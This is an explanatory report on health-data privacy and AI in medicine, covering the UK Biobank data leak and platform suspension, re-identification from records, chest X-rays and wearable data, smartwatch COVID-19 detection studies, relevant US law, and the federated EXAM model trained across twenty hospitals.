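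The number of people affected is also uncertain. The figure of 500,000 comes from a seller's description, backed by screenshots of a small part of the data. Four of the five datasets the contractor obtained were free public statistics, and the fifth held limited health information on a subset of participants. UK Biobank was already paying this firm to watch the internet for leaks, but neither the firm nor UK Biobank's own searches had found the listings before the email arrived.

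### Suspension and the new export checks

UK Biobank closed its platform to all researchers on 23 April, at the government's request, and stopped analyses in progress. It told 28,582 researchers to expect access again in early May, but the platform did not reopen then. In a later notice, *UKB-RAP* (2026), chief executive Collins promised to restore access in stages from September, but in mid-September users were still asking when they could log in. Doctoral students had warned that they would miss thesis deadlines, and other researchers that they would miss milestones their funding depended on.

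The main change is an airlock, a holding area that every file must pass through before it leaves the platform. A checker opens the file and looks for the records of individuals. The plan has three stages:

1. Researchers return to the platform but cannot take any results out.
2. Staff check files by hand, with limited capacity. UK Biobank estimated that doing this for all its users would need more than 80 full-time employees.
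3. Software does most of the checking. Collins gave early 2027 as the target, while the committee's detailed timetable ends between April and June 2027.

Institutions also have to confirm that they have deleted the data from finished projects before their researchers can return.

On 22 October Collins announced that an independent security company had found the platform met the requirements. UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that supply its health records, according to *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), an article by the Chinese business news outlet Caixin. A meeting on 16 December is due to include an update on the staged reopening, according to the University of Manchester's invitation, *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026).

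An airlock would probably have stopped the April exports, because a table with one row per participant is easy to recognise. Trained AI models are harder to check. The committee saw a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce them, and wanted a faster review of that risk. An airlock also has no effect on copies that left before 2024. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the April leak to argue that checking researchers before they get access is not enough, and that the institution holding the data must also be accountable for what happens to it afterwards. UK Biobank had relied on signed contracts and annual reports for that, and the 700 missing confirmations of deletion show that it learned little from them about what happened to the data.

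### Finding one volunteer's record

The Guardian tested whether someone could trace a person in the exposed data. A participant agreed to help, and a reporter then followed four steps.

1. The participant gave the reporter her month and year of birth and details of a major operation.
2. The reporter searched the exposed data for people born in that month.
3. Among those people, the reporter looked for someone with that operation.
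4. One record fitted, and it was hers. It listed her hospital diagnoses, including those she had not needed to mention.

A rough calculation shows why so little information was enough. According to *Introduction to UK Biobank*, 46% of participants are men, which leaves about 270,000 women. They joined between the ages of 40 and 69, so their births span about 30 years, or 360 months. Suppose the births are spread evenly and each woman has had one recorded operation, on a random day in the past 25 years.

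| What the searcher knows | Average number of other participants who fit |
|---|---|
| Sex | 270,000 |
| Sex, and month and year of birth | 750 |
| The same, and the month of the operation | 2.5 |
| The same, and the exact day of the operation | 0.08 |

On the last line, more than nine in ten women are the only match. If every woman had had three operations instead of one, the average number of other matches would rise to about 0.25, and nearly four in five women would still be the only match. A searcher who knows only the month of the operation can compensate by knowing its type. If one operation in ten is of that type, the average number of other matches falls from 2.5 to 0.25.

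These figures assume that the searcher knows the woman took part. UK Biobank holds only about 2% of British people in her age group. If the searcher doesn't know whether she joined, a single record matching her birth month and operation day has only about a 20% chance of being hers, because a coincidental match is more likely than her having joined. Adding the kind of operation raises that to about 70%, and the date of a second hospital stay makes it almost certain. Participants also tell people that they take part, as Collins does in his letter to the volunteers.

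Organisations that release data on a sample of people often defend the release by arguing that a matching record might belong to somebody else. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, examined how strong this defence is. Their statistical model learns from a sample how characteristics such as age, sex and marital status occur together, then estimates the chance that a particular combination belongs to only one person in the whole population. They tested it on 210 populations for which they knew the true answer, and its AUC for identifying unique people ranged from 0.84 to 0.97.

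One study estimated that 15 demographic characteristics would be enough to correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. The figure assumes that the searcher knows all 15 and that the records contain no mistakes, so a casual searcher would succeed less often. Still, it shows that including only a small part of the population in a dataset gives little protection if the dataset has enough details about each person, and medical datasets usually have far more than 15.

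### Chest X-rays as identifiers

Deleting identifying columns does not protect patients when the image itself identifies them. In *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature of medical chest X-ray data*, Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022) trained a network to decide whether two chest X-rays showed the same person. They used the American archive that supplied DeGrave and colleagues' comparison images. Two identical branches of the network each reduce one X-ray to a list of numbers, and a final part compares the lists.

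On pairs of images not used in training, the network reached an AUC of 0.994 and was correct 95.6% of the time. It could match scans of the same patient even when they were taken ten or more years apart. The team also trained a network to rank a whole collection by similarity to one X-ray, and the top-ranked image came from the same patient in 99.6% of searches. The networks also worked on collections not used in training, including a public set of COVID-19 images, though less well, with the top-ranked image correct in up to 94.4% of searches.

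An insurer that held a customer's X-ray could in principle search a public archive for the matching image and read the diagnoses stored with it. Such an attack would be harder than the test scores suggest, partly because both X-rays in each test pair came from the same collection, whereas the insurer's copy might come from another hospital with different equipment. An accuracy of 95.6% is also too low for searching a large archive pair by pair. If the network wrongly matched the customer to 4.4% of other patients, one search through the archive's roughly 30,000 patients would produce more than 1,300 false matches. Sorting the images by similarity would avoid this long list, but some image would always come first, even if the patient weren't in the archive.

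The attack also requires an X-ray with the patient's name on it, which few people outside hospitals have, though each theft of hospital records makes this less of an obstacle. Readings from wearable sensors can identify people too, but chest X-rays are a particular problem for diagnostic AI because they have no obvious part to remove. UK Biobank can blur the face in a brain scan and leave the brain intact, but the ribs, heart and lungs that probably identify a patient in a chest X-ray are the parts a doctor or model needs to see.

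### UK Biobank's answer

After the Guardian's report, Collins told the participants that UK Biobank had "no evidence of any of you being unwillingly identified" in 14 years. The June report repeats this and adds a rate, fewer than one in 500,000. The claim may well be true, but the rate is weak evidence for it. Somebody who looked up a neighbour or a former partner in a leaked file would have no reason to tell UK Biobank, and the person they looked up would probably never find out. UK Biobank cannot detect such a search, and it learned about even the sale listings only because a stranger wrote in.

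Collins also argued that the Guardian's test did not breach confidentiality, because the participant had supplied the details herself and a stranger would need matching information from another source. He is right about strangers, but relatives, colleagues and employers often know someone's birth month and the date of an operation, and many patients write about their surgery online. The campaign group medConfidential replies in *Why the Biobank breaches matter to you* that a person who mentions one operation has not agreed to show the rest of their medical history. That seems the better argument. The volunteer consented to the Guardian's search, but it would have worked equally well without her consent.

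The chair of the oversight committee, Bernard Taylor, went further in a letter introducing the June report. He wrote that researchers receive no "indirectly identifiable information" and gave a rare occupation as an example of what UK Biobank leaves out. The Guardian used indirect information of this kind to find its volunteer. The exposed file included dated diagnoses, so it would have failed even the American Safe Harbor rule, which allows no date more exact than a year. Under British law, data labelled "de-identified" can still be personal. As Rocher and Morley point out, the Information Commissioner's guidance treats data as personal if someone could identify people in it with public sources and ordinary investigation.

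UK Biobank's defence is partly sound. It has tens of thousands of researchers, and no participant is known to have been harmed by re-identification. Nobody has shown that the leaked files could be used to identify participants in bulk, which would require matching details on hundreds of thousands of people. The more realistic danger is that someone who already knows a little about a particular person could search for them in the files.

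Most participants seem willing to accept the risk of re-identification. UK Biobank wrote to about 425,000 of them, and by 22 May only 158 had confirmed they were withdrawing, slightly fewer than the 166 who left after earlier press reports about Chinese researchers' access. But participants had no reliable estimate of the risk when they decided. The committee found a "lack of hard evidence" on re-identification and recommended that UK Biobank commission outside research, with other health databases, into what the newest AI models could do with the data.

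## Smartwatch data and the early detection of COVID-19

Chest X-rays mostly come from people who already feel ill, but many people pass on COVID-19 before they have symptoms. Smartwatches and fitness bands offered a possible way to find those people sooner because they record pulse, movement and sleep around the clock. About one in five Americans wore one in 2020. Research groups in several countries asked wearers to share their readings, and hundreds of thousands did. The readings were a weak indicator of infection, but they can identify a person much as a chest X-ray can.

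### How a watch can pick up an infection

A smartwatch measures heart rate by shining light into the wrist and detecting how much comes back as blood pulses through the skin. A motion sensor counts steps and, together with the heart rate, shows roughly when the wearer is asleep. Infection changes all three measurements. *Machine learning-based optimization of pre-symptomatic COVID-19 detection through smartwatch* (Cho, Kim et al., 2022) cites an average rise of 8.5 heartbeats per minute for each degree Celsius of fever. Ill people also tend to walk less and sleep longer.

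A single heart rate reading is of little use because healthy people differ so much. One person's normal resting rate may be 45 beats per minute and another's 90, but each person's rate usually varies by only about three beats in a week. Detection programs therefore compare wearers' readings with their own earlier ones. If someone's resting rate is normally 58, two nights at 65 may trigger an alert. The comparison requires weeks of continuous readings from before the illness, so a study has to collect far more data on healthy days than on sick ones.

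A raised pulse also has many causes besides infection. In *Real-time alerting system for COVID-19 and other stress events using wearable data* (Alavi, Bogu and colleagues, 2021), participants linked their alerts to stress, alcohol, hard exercise and travel.

### DETECT and the Stanford studies

The DETECT study, run by Giorgio Quer and colleagues at the Scripps Research Translational Institute in California, enrolled 30,529 Americans between March and June 2020. They shared data from their own devices, mostly Fitbits, and reported symptoms and test results through an app. According to *Smartwatch data help detect COVID-19* (Zhu, Watkinson and Clifton, 2020), 3,811 participants reported symptoms, but only 54 of them reported a positive test and 279 a negative one.

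For these 333 people, Quer's team compared the week after symptoms began with an earlier baseline period. Symptoms alone separated the infected from the uninfected with an AUC of 0.71, and adding the watch readings raised it to 0.80. Resting heart rate alone scored 0.52, close to guessing, and most of the useful information came from sleep and steps. Everyone in this comparison already had symptoms, so it did not test early detection.

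Gadaleta, Radin and colleagues (2021), in *Passive detection of COVID-19 with wearable sensors and explainable machine learning algorithms*, repeated the work when DETECT had grown to 38,911 people, 1,118 of whom reported a positive test. The new model reached an AUC of 0.83 for people with symptoms, but that figure included readings from the five days after the test. With earlier readings only, the AUC fell to 0.78, and for people who had reported no symptoms it fell to 0.66. Cleary, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *A caveat to using wearable sensor data for COVID-19 detection*, explain that later readings can make a model look more accurate because people who learn they are infected stay at home, so their step counts drop even if the virus has not slowed them down.

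In the Stanford study, Tejaswini Mishra, Michael Snyder and colleagues looked for signs of infection before symptoms began. Of the 5,262 participants, 114 had COVID-19 and gave the dates of their symptoms and diagnosis, but only 32 of these had enough watch data to analyse. Zhu and colleagues report that 22 of the 32 would have received an alert on or before the day their symptoms began. One of the Stanford methods could have worked in real time, and would have alerted 15 (63%) of the 24 people with at least four weeks of data. Healthy participants would also have received alerts, some possibly caused by the end-of-year holidays.

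Cho and colleagues reanalysed the Stanford data with a different algorithm and found unusual heart rates before symptoms in 21 infected people, where the original method had found them in 15. The first anomalies appeared on average 11 days before symptoms. Since the average time from infection to symptoms is under seven days, some of these anomalies probably appeared before the person had caught the virus.

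Snyder's group then tested live alerts. Alavi and colleagues enrolled 3,318 people from November 2020 and sent each a daily red or green signal based on overnight resting heart rate. Of 84 people with COVID-19, 67 (80%, the detection rate in the paper's abstract) had a red alert at some point in the three weeks up to their first symptoms, or up to their positive test if they had no symptoms. Fifty of the 84 had been infected before they enrolled, so the team ran the algorithm on their past data.

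On days when participants were presumed free of COVID-19, the system produced 12,186 red alerts and 87,124 green ones. About 12% of these days were red, although some red alerts reflected other infections. At that rate, 10,000 wearers would receive roughly 1,200 red alerts a day. Even if 50 of them had early COVID-19 and the system flagged them all, only about one red alert in 25 would go to someone with COVID-19.

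The false alarms also weaken the 80% figure. People without COVID-19 had a little over one red day in three weeks, and red days tended to come in runs of three or four. On those numbers, about three in ten uninfected people would have had an alert in any three-week period, so some of the 67 were probably alerted by chance.

### The randomised trial and the newer models

The most rigorous test was COVID-RED, a Dutch trial that randomised 17,825 adults in 2021 (Zwiers, Brakenhoff and colleagues, 2025, *Remote early detection of SARS-CoV-2 infections using a wearable-based algorithm*). Participants wore a bracelet at night that measured pulse, breathing, skin temperature and blood flow, and recorded their symptoms in an app diary. Alerts used both the bracelet and the diary for three months and the diary alone for another three, in a randomly assigned order. Blood tests caught infections that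 participants had not noticed, which earlier studies would have missed.

The main results cover the second three-month period and 3,811 people who had worn the bracelet and filled in the diary often enough.

| | Bracelet and symptom diary | Symptom diary alone |
|---|---|---|
| Infected people who received an alert | 128 of 129 | 51 of 110 |
| Uninfected people who received an alert | 1,777 of 1,791 | 623 of 1,781 |
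| Share of alerted people who were infected | 6.7% | 7.6% |
| Share of all participants who were infected | 6.7% | 5.8% |

The bracelet algorithm caught nearly every infection because it alerted nearly everybody. Over the three months, the people it alerted were exactly as likely to be infected as participants in general, so an alert carried no information. Alerts based on the diary alone were slightly more informative. The bracelet group's alerts came earlier, at a median of seven days before the positive test, compared with zero for the diary (the paper's abstract swaps the two figures). But seven days was the earliest the analysis could record, and an algorithm that raises an alarm on at least half of all healthy days will usually have raised one a week before any event.

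Zwiers and colleagues explain that they set the alarm threshold low to catch people without symptoms, and that the algorithm could not tell COVID-19 from other infections. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more cases. An economic evaluation of the trial concluded that giving the bracelet to the general population would probably not be cost-effective.

Newer models have done better, though on easier tests. Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sensor Data*, trained a model at Apple on 2.5 billion hours of data from 162,000 wearers. Combined with a second model that reads the pulse signal directly, it separated weeks with a respiratory infection from healthy weeks with an AUC of 0.763. López-Vizcaíno (2026), in *Early Detection of Infectious Diseases Using Wearable Sensor Data*, used older Fitbit records from 435 people and flagged illness about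 five and a half days before diagnosis. Its F1 score, which combines the share of illnesses caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.784 out of 1. An optional rule requiring warnings to last two days reduces false alarms. The study was retrospective, so nobody received an alert.

According to McGill University's *Montreal researchers use AI and wearable sensors to detect inflammation*, a model using data from a ring, a watch and a shirt predicted inflammation with nearly 90% sensitivity. The researchers had given the 55 healthy adults in the study a live flu vaccine, so they knew exactly when the "infection" began. A watch maker would not know this about its users. *COVID-19 Early Detection in Doctors and Healthcare Workers (CEDiD) study*, a small study, had less success. It describes nine health workers who caught the virus while wearing medical-grade sensors, and whose readings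 changed but in no consistent direction.

Predicting outbreaks in a whole population requires less accuracy about each person, because individual errors partly cancel out. UKHSA's *AI sleep data could provide one-week early warning of flu and COVID-19* (2026) reports that coughs recorded by a sleep app could signal outbreaks early. Germany's public health institute pursued a similar idea in April 2020.

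### Corona-Datenspende

The Robert Koch Institute released Corona-Datenspende ("corona data donation") on 7 April 2020, with the Berlin company Thryve as its technical partner. More than 500,000 people volunteered. The institute wanted to use raised heart rates and changes in activity and sleep to estimate how many people in each district had a fever, and to publish the result as a map. The app did not diagnose anyone. Donors gave their postcode, sex, height, weight and approximate age, and the app assigned each donor a pseudonym.

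Most people who download such an app would assume that the data travels from the watch to the phone and from there to the institute. For most donors it took a different route:

1. The watch sent its readings to the manufacturer's app on the phone.
2. That app uploaded them to the manufacturer's servers, where they sat in an account with the customer's name.
3. The donor logged in to that account through Corona-Datenspende, which gave the institute's system an access token, a digital key to the account.
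4. The institute's system used the token to fetch readings straight from the manufacturer, day after day, without involving the phone.

Apple's Health app was an exception because it stores its data on the phone.

The Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers, examined the app from the outside and published its findings that April. It reported that the token potentially gave access to the donor's full name and to fitness data from before the donation began, as well as to the donated readings. Removing the app from the phone did not cancel the token, so the institute could keep collecting data from people who thought they had stopped donating. The institute had described the data as pseudonymised, but it pseudonymised most donors' data only after receiving it, where donors could not check the process. The club also found weaknesses in the login process that could let an attacker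 intercept access credentials.

The institute said it would examine the points. It maintained publicly that it never knew donors' names or addresses. Both accounts can be true, since the institute may never have looked at the names its tokens allowed it to see. But donors had to trust it not to look, and an intruder who stole the tokens could have used them to see the names.

The fever map needed only each donor's district and one number a day showing how far their readings were from normal. A phone could have calculated that number and sent only that and the district. The fuller record, from around 190,000 active participants a month, did prove useful later. Marc Wiedermann and colleagues (2023) used two years of readings from the project to show that heart rate, activity and sleep changed less after infection in vaccinated people and returned to normal faster. That analysis required following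 the same people for months, so the institute had a reason to keep individual records, though not to hold keys to named accounts.

### Why sensor data is hard to de-identify

A heart-rate record with the name removed still contains thousands of measurements that together may fit only one person. *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* (2018) tested this kind of reidentification with step and movement data from a US national health survey. Given basic demographic details and activity averaged over 20-minute periods, a machine learning model matched about 95% of some 4,700 adults to the right record. Averaging, a standard way of making data less precise, gave little protection here.

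Lucy Chikwetu and colleagues reviewed the wider evidence in the *Lancet Digital Health* in 2023. They screened 17,625 papers and included 72 that tried to identify people, or confirm their identity, from wearable recordings. The correct identification rate was typically between 86% and 100%. Between 1 and 300 seconds of recording could be enough, even from sensors most people would not think of as identifying, such as those used for electrocardiograms, which trace the heart's electrical activity.

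As with chest X-rays, the attacker needs a labelled recording of the same person to compare against, and matching gets harder as the group grows. A stranger who downloads a research file usually has no such recording, but the watch's manufacturer does, and an employer that runs a fitness scheme or a former partner who still has the account password may have one too. Any of them could use a "de-identified" file from a COVID-19 study to learn the person's test result.

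Location data makes the task even easier. *Ethics of Wearable-Based Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Detection* describes a researcher who published a map of one week of his own movements, which showed where he lived and worked. GPS is optional on most watches and none of the COVID-19 detectors above needed it, so a study can leave it out, but it still has to collect pulse data.

The same signals also reveal things unrelated to COVID-19. Apple's combined model predicted a wearer's age to within about two and a half years on average and their sex almost perfectly, although some of its inputs came from formulas that already used age and sex. It identified weeks of pregnancy with an AUC of 0.921, much better than it detected infections, so a volunteer who shares her data to help stop an epidemic may also reveal a pregnancy she has not yet told anyone about. Erturk and colleagues also tested the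 model on medical histories and medicines, including antidepressants. Lopez, Hickey and colleagues (2026) used such data to study students' mental health in *Student Mental Health Screening via Fitbit Data Collected During the COVID-19 Pandemic*.

Research teams have made different choices about publishing smartwatch data. The Stanford team made the recordings of 120 participants public, and *lagCI enables inference of temporal causal relationships from dense multi-omic time series* reused them to test a statistical method unrelated to detecting COVID-19. The COVID-RED team also published its data. Google's *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) studied 13,917 Fitbit users who described their symptoms to an AI system, and found that heart rate and sleep shifted in the days before people reported what the system judged to be a respiratory infection. Google released de-identified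 conversations to qualified researchers but withheld the raw watch data because some of it "could not be fully anonymized". Withholding the data is safer for the volunteers but makes the wearable results harder to check.

### What American law covers

HIPAA, the US law whose list of 18 identifiers defines de-identified health data, binds health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and companies that handle records on their behalf. A company that sells watches to consumers is usually none of these, so if a patient sends her heart-rate chart to her cardiologist, HIPAA protects the copy in the hospital's files but not the original on the manufacturer's server.

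*What Clinicians Should Tell Patients About Wearable Devices and Data Privacy* advises doctors to tell patients that the manufacturer probably owns their data and is very likely to share or sell it. The review cites a survey of 106 health and fitness app users, 53% of whom did not know how their device stored or handled their information. European law is broader, but according to *Wearable Devices in Cardiovascular Care* (2026), it too covers consumer devices only in part. The paper also reports audits that found unencrypted storage and weak login checks.

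Two American rules fill some of the gap. The first is the Federal Trade Commission's Health Breach Notification Rule, which dates from 2009 and applies to companies outside HIPAA that keep personal health records. An amendment that took effect on 29 July 2024 made clear that this includes many health apps and fitness trackers. A company must tell affected users about a breach within 60 days, and must tell the commission at the same time if the breach involves 500 or more people. A breach can be a company sharing data without the user's permission, as well as a theft by hackers. The commission first enforced the rule in 2023, against the prescription-discount company GoodRx, which paid $1.5 million after sharing users' health information with advertisers. The rule mainly requires companies to report breaches, and it does not limit how much data they collect.

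Washington State's My Health My Data Act goes further. Most of it took effect on 31 March 2024, and small businesses had until the end of June to comply. A company needs consent to collect health data beyond what the customer's chosen service requires, separate consent to share it, and a signed authorisation to sell it. Customers can have their data deleted and can sue. The first private lawsuit under the law was filed against Amazon in February 2025. The law expressly covers vital signs and bodily measurements, and it also covers health facts that an algorithm infers from other data, such as a pregnancy predicted from step counts.

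The law exempts de-identified data only if nobody could reasonably link it to a person. Given the findings of Chikwetu and colleagues, a company would struggle to argue that a continuous pulse recording meets that test. The law also exempts much research already covered by federal rules for human subjects, so participants in a study such as DETECT depend mainly on its consent form and ethics board for protection. People in states without such a law rely on the federal rule and the manufacturer's privacy policy.

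### Training on the phone or watch itself

Federated learning could in principle train a detector without collecting anyone's readings. *Federated Learning for Smart Healthcare* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which each phone or watch acts as a site and the server selects which devices take part.

Federated learning works on real phones for some tasks. Google has used it since 2017 to train the word suggestions of its Android keyboard, on phones that are idle, charging and on Wi-Fi. In December 2020 Google also released a health research app whose first study, with Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard Medical School, looked at respiratory illness. Answers stayed on the participants' phones, and researchers received only combined results. The study aimed to produce statistics about groups, such as how illness related to trips outside the home, rather than to detect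 illness from smartwatch data.

Most research on federated models for wearables has used simulations, in which researchers keep all the data on their own computers and divide it as though each person's share sat on a separate device. FedHealth, an early system from 2019, was tested this way on recordings of 30 volunteers walking, sitting and climbing stairs. In 2021, Adam Sadilek and colleagues at Google reran existing health studies in simulated federated form and got results close to those from pooled data. Such experiments show that the mathematics works, but not what happens when half the phones are switched off or owners refuse to let a health app drain the battery. DETECT, both Stanford studies and Corona-Datenspende all sent readings to central servers.

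A COVID-19 detector would be harder to train on phones than a keyboard's next-word prediction model. The keyboard model can be trained on each word the user types, but a phone has no record of whether its owner is infected unless the owner takes a test and enters the result. In DETECT, only about one participant in 90 both reported symptoms and gave a test result in the first ten weeks. Most phones would also hold data only from healthy days, so their updates would all push the model towards predicting "healthy".

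Federated learning may not save bandwidth for smartwatch data either. Nguyen and colleagues list reduced communication as one of its benefits, because updates are generally much smaller than the data. That holds for archives of CT scans, but the weekly record that Apple's researchers fed to their model has only 27 measurements for each of 168 hours, or about 4,500 numbers. A device training even a modest neural network with a million weights would send back more than 200 times as many in every round.

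The simplest alerts need no shared training. The overnight heart-rate rule that Alavi and colleagues used compares each wearer's readings only with that wearer's own, and they designed it to need little computing power. Their study ran it in the cloud, but a phone could run it without sending data to anyone. The developers would then not know how many infections the rule missed or how many false alarms it raised, unless some wearers agreed to report their alerts and test results.

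## EXAM: twenty institutions train one model without moving their records

Federated learning suits hospitals better than phones. A hospital's servers run all day, its staff can install software, and its records already show which patients became seriously ill. In 2020, twenty institutions in North and South America, Europe and Asia used the method to train EXAM, a model that predicts how much oxygen a patient who arrives with COVID-19 symptoms will need over the next one to three days. No institution gave another its training records, and the shared model outperformed the models each institution trained alone. But ethics boards let the institutions use the records without asking patients, and the researchers could not investigate most of the model's mistakes.

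### Federated averaging

EXAM used federated averaging, the best-known algorithm for federated learning. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, devised it at Google for training models on phones. Training runs in rounds, and each round has four steps:

1. The coordinating server sends the current global model to the sites.
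2. Each site trains its copy on its own records for a fixed number of passes.
3. Each site sends back its new weights, or the changes to them, and tells the server how much data it trained on.
4. The server averages the weights, counting each site in proportion to its data. The result is the new global model.

Suppose k hospitals take part. Hospital 1 has n₁ patients and ends its training with the value w₁ for one particular weight, hospital 2 has n₂ patients and the value w₂, and so on. The server then sets that weight in the global model to

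w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + nₖwₖ) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ)

Take three hospitals of unequal size and a weight that stands at 0.50 when the round begins.

| Hospital | Patients | Weight after local training | Patients × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.60 | 360 |
| B | 300 | 0.40 | 120 |
| C | 100 | 0.90 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 570 |

The new value is 570 ÷ 1,000, or 0.57. A plain average would give 0.63, because Hospital C's 100 patients would count for as much as Hospital A's 600. The server repeats this calculation for every weight in the model and sends out the results for the next round.

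*Privacy-preserving Federated Brain Tumour Segmentation* (Li, Milletari et al., 2019) compared the two kinds of average on brain scans from 13 institutions. The average that took size into account produced the better model, but it gives a small hospital little influence. Training at Hospital C raised the weight by 0.40 but added only 0.04 to the global model.

Averaging works only because every site starts the round from the same model. McMahan and colleagues trained two networks to read handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. The average of the two networks performed badly when they had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it did much better on the full collection of images than either network alone.

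The other design choice is how long each site trains before it reports back. If every site took a single step using all its records, the average would exactly equal one step on the pooled records. But training takes many steps, and communicating after each one would be slow. McMahan and colleagues let the sites take many steps between communication rounds, which reduced the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in their experiments. The sites' copies of the model drift apart between rounds, especially if the sites have different kinds of patients, so the final model is not exactly the one that pooling would give.

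### How the hospitals built EXAM

The project began with a model that Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, had trained on data from more than 7,000 of its patients. NVIDIA, the chip maker, supplied the software and organised the attempt to retrain the model on data from elsewhere. Five of the twenty institutions were Mass General Brigham hospitals. The others included hospitals or universities in Cambridge, Tokyo, Taiwan, Bangkok, Toronto and San Francisco, and a Brazilian diagnostics company.

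NVIDIA's announcement, Flores's *Triaging COVID-19 Patients* (2020), was headlined "20 Hospitals in 20 Days", but that covers only the training, and the whole project took much longer. *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan, Roth and colleagues, 2021) gives a fuller timeline. The team recruited the institutions between March and May 2020, and the sites began preparing their data in June. The last dataset was added in September. The team carried out 140 training runs between August and October and released the model at the end of October. With federated learning, the hospitals didn't have to transfer records, but each one still had to find the right patients and extract the right measurements.

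The sites prepared 16,148 cases, each a patient who had come to an emergency department, had a chest X-ray there and taken a swab test for COVID-19. Many tested negative, and the team let negative cases make up as much as 95% of a site's total. The model used the first X-ray and about 20 facts from the record, including age, blood pressure, breathing rate, blood oxygen and a range of blood tests. It did not use the swab result, which doctors often lack when they decide where to send a patient.

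EXAM gives each patient two scores between 0 and 1, one for the next 24 hours and one for the next 72. In training, the correct answer depended on the most intensive treatment the patient went on to receive:

| Outcome within the period | Correct score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary air | 0 |
| Low-flow oxygen | 0.25 |
| High-flow oxygen or a mask that assists breathing | 0.5 |
| Mechanical ventilator | 0.75 |
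| Death | 1 |

The model has two parts. The first is a network that reduces the X-ray to 512 numbers, and the second combines those numbers with the measurements. The team trained only the second part, for 200 rounds, with one pass through each site's records per round. The first part had already been trained on a public archive of chest X-rays, and the team kept it fixed because some of its layers work poorly when data differ between sites. The twenty institutions' data therefore changed how EXAM combines X-rays with measurements such as blood tests, but not how it reads X-rays.

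Boston's data also shaped the model outside the averaging step. A shared model needs measurements on a common scale, and the sites took that scale from the Mass General Brigham hospitals. If a site had never recorded a measurement, it filled the gap with the Mass General Brigham average.

### What the shared model gained

Each site set aside a fifth of its cases for testing and also trained a model only on its own data. The results below are averages over the sites. Each AUC is the average of three AUCs, for predicting whether a patient would need at least low-flow oxygen, need at least high-flow oxygen, and need a ventilator or die.

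| Test | Models trained at one site | Federated model | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours, on the site's own patients | 0.795 | 0.920 | 16% |
| 24 hours, on patients from all sites | 0.667 | 0.920 | 38% |
| 72 hours, on the site's own patients | 0.760 | 0.899 | 18% |
| 72 hours, on patients from all sites | 0.669 | 0.899 | 34% |

The 16% and 38% gains that NVIDIA and others publicised are both relative. The AUC rose by 0.125, which is 16% of 0.795, but this does not mean that EXAM was right about 16 more patients in every hundred. Percentages of an AUC are also awkward because guessing scores 0.5 rather than 0. Measured from 0.5, the same improvement is 42%. It is clearer to say that a single-site model ranked the sicker of two patients higher about 80 times in 100, and the federated model 92 times.

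The federated model did better than the site's own model at all 18 sites that had enough varied outcomes for the 24-hour comparison, but the gains varied widely. The AUC rose from 0.910 to 0.938 at the largest site, and from 0.542, barely better than guessing, to 0.875 at another. The average counts each site equally, so small hospitals with weak local models contribute much of the 16% gain.

Some of those hospitals had very few test patients. One had 20, only two of whom needed high-flow oxygen or more. In identifying those two, the federated model scored 0.833 and the local one 0.694, a difference of five out of the 36 possible pairings of a severe case with a milder one. The local models may also have been weaker than necessary. An earlier version of the paper, Flores, Dayan and colleagues (2021), *Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients*, notes that a site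 could get more from its own data by tuning the training more thoroughly.

Dayan and colleagues found that, at one small site, the federated model predicted who would need a ventilator or die within 72 hours better than the site's own model or models borrowed from larger hospitals. On the site's 70 test patients, the federated model had an AUC of 0.970, compared with 0.874 for the site's own model and an average of 0.875 for models from five Boston hospitals. Across the whole project, the size of a site's dataset only partly explained how well its model worked elsewhere (the correlation was 0.43 for the 24-hour task), which supports the view that the variety of the data matters as well as the amount.

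The study could not compare EXAM with a model trained on pooled records, because nobody had pooled them. Li and colleagues could make that comparison in their brain-scan study because they had a whole public dataset, which they split as if it belonged to 13 sites. Their federated model did about as well as the pooled one but needed about twice as many passes through the data.

The team then tested EXAM at three Massachusetts hospitals that had not taken part in the training.

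| Hospital | Cases | Confirmed COVID-19 | Ventilated or died within 24 hours | AUC at 24 hours | AUC at 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooley Dickinson | 840 | 244 | 22 | 0.944 | 0.924 |
| Martha's Vineyard | 399 | 30 | 4 | 0.901 | 0.916 |
| Nantucket Cottage | 264 | 29 | 0 | Not calculable | 0.927 |

At Cooley Dickinson the researchers set a threshold for predicting a ventilator or death within 24 hours and applied it to 818 of the cases. EXAM flagged 19 of the 20 patients who had that outcome (a sensitivity of 95%) and 94 of the 798 who did not (a specificity of 88%). About one in six flagged patients went on to a ventilator or died, compared with one in 40 of all patients. That could help a doctor decide whom to watch closely, though most of the alarms would be false. The sensitivity of 100% at Martha's Vineyard is based on four patients.

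These results are good evidence that EXAM worked beyond the hospitals that trained it, which few COVID-19 models had shown. They don't show how well it would work in a new country, because all three hospitals were in the same state as the five Mass General Brigham sites, came under the same ethics board, and may well have treated patients similarly. Part of the task was also easy, because EXAM's inputs included the oxygen support a patient was already getting in the emergency department.

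### What left the hospitals

Federation achieved its main aim. The twenty institutions sent no patient records to the server or to one another, so the project created no central copy. The University of Cambridge's *World first for AI and machine learning to treat COVID-19 patients worldwide* called the patient data "fully anonymised". The paper describes the records as de-identified, which is a weaker claim because a chest X-ray can itself identify a patient. The difference mattered less here than at UK Biobank because the files never left the hospitals.

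Although the records stayed in place, the hospitals sent model updates to a server on Amazon's cloud in each round. Encryption protected the updates from eavesdroppers, but the server still received each hospital's update separately before averaging them. McMahan and colleagues had acknowledged that federated learning requires some trust in the server. The publicity for EXAM hardly mentioned this need for trust.

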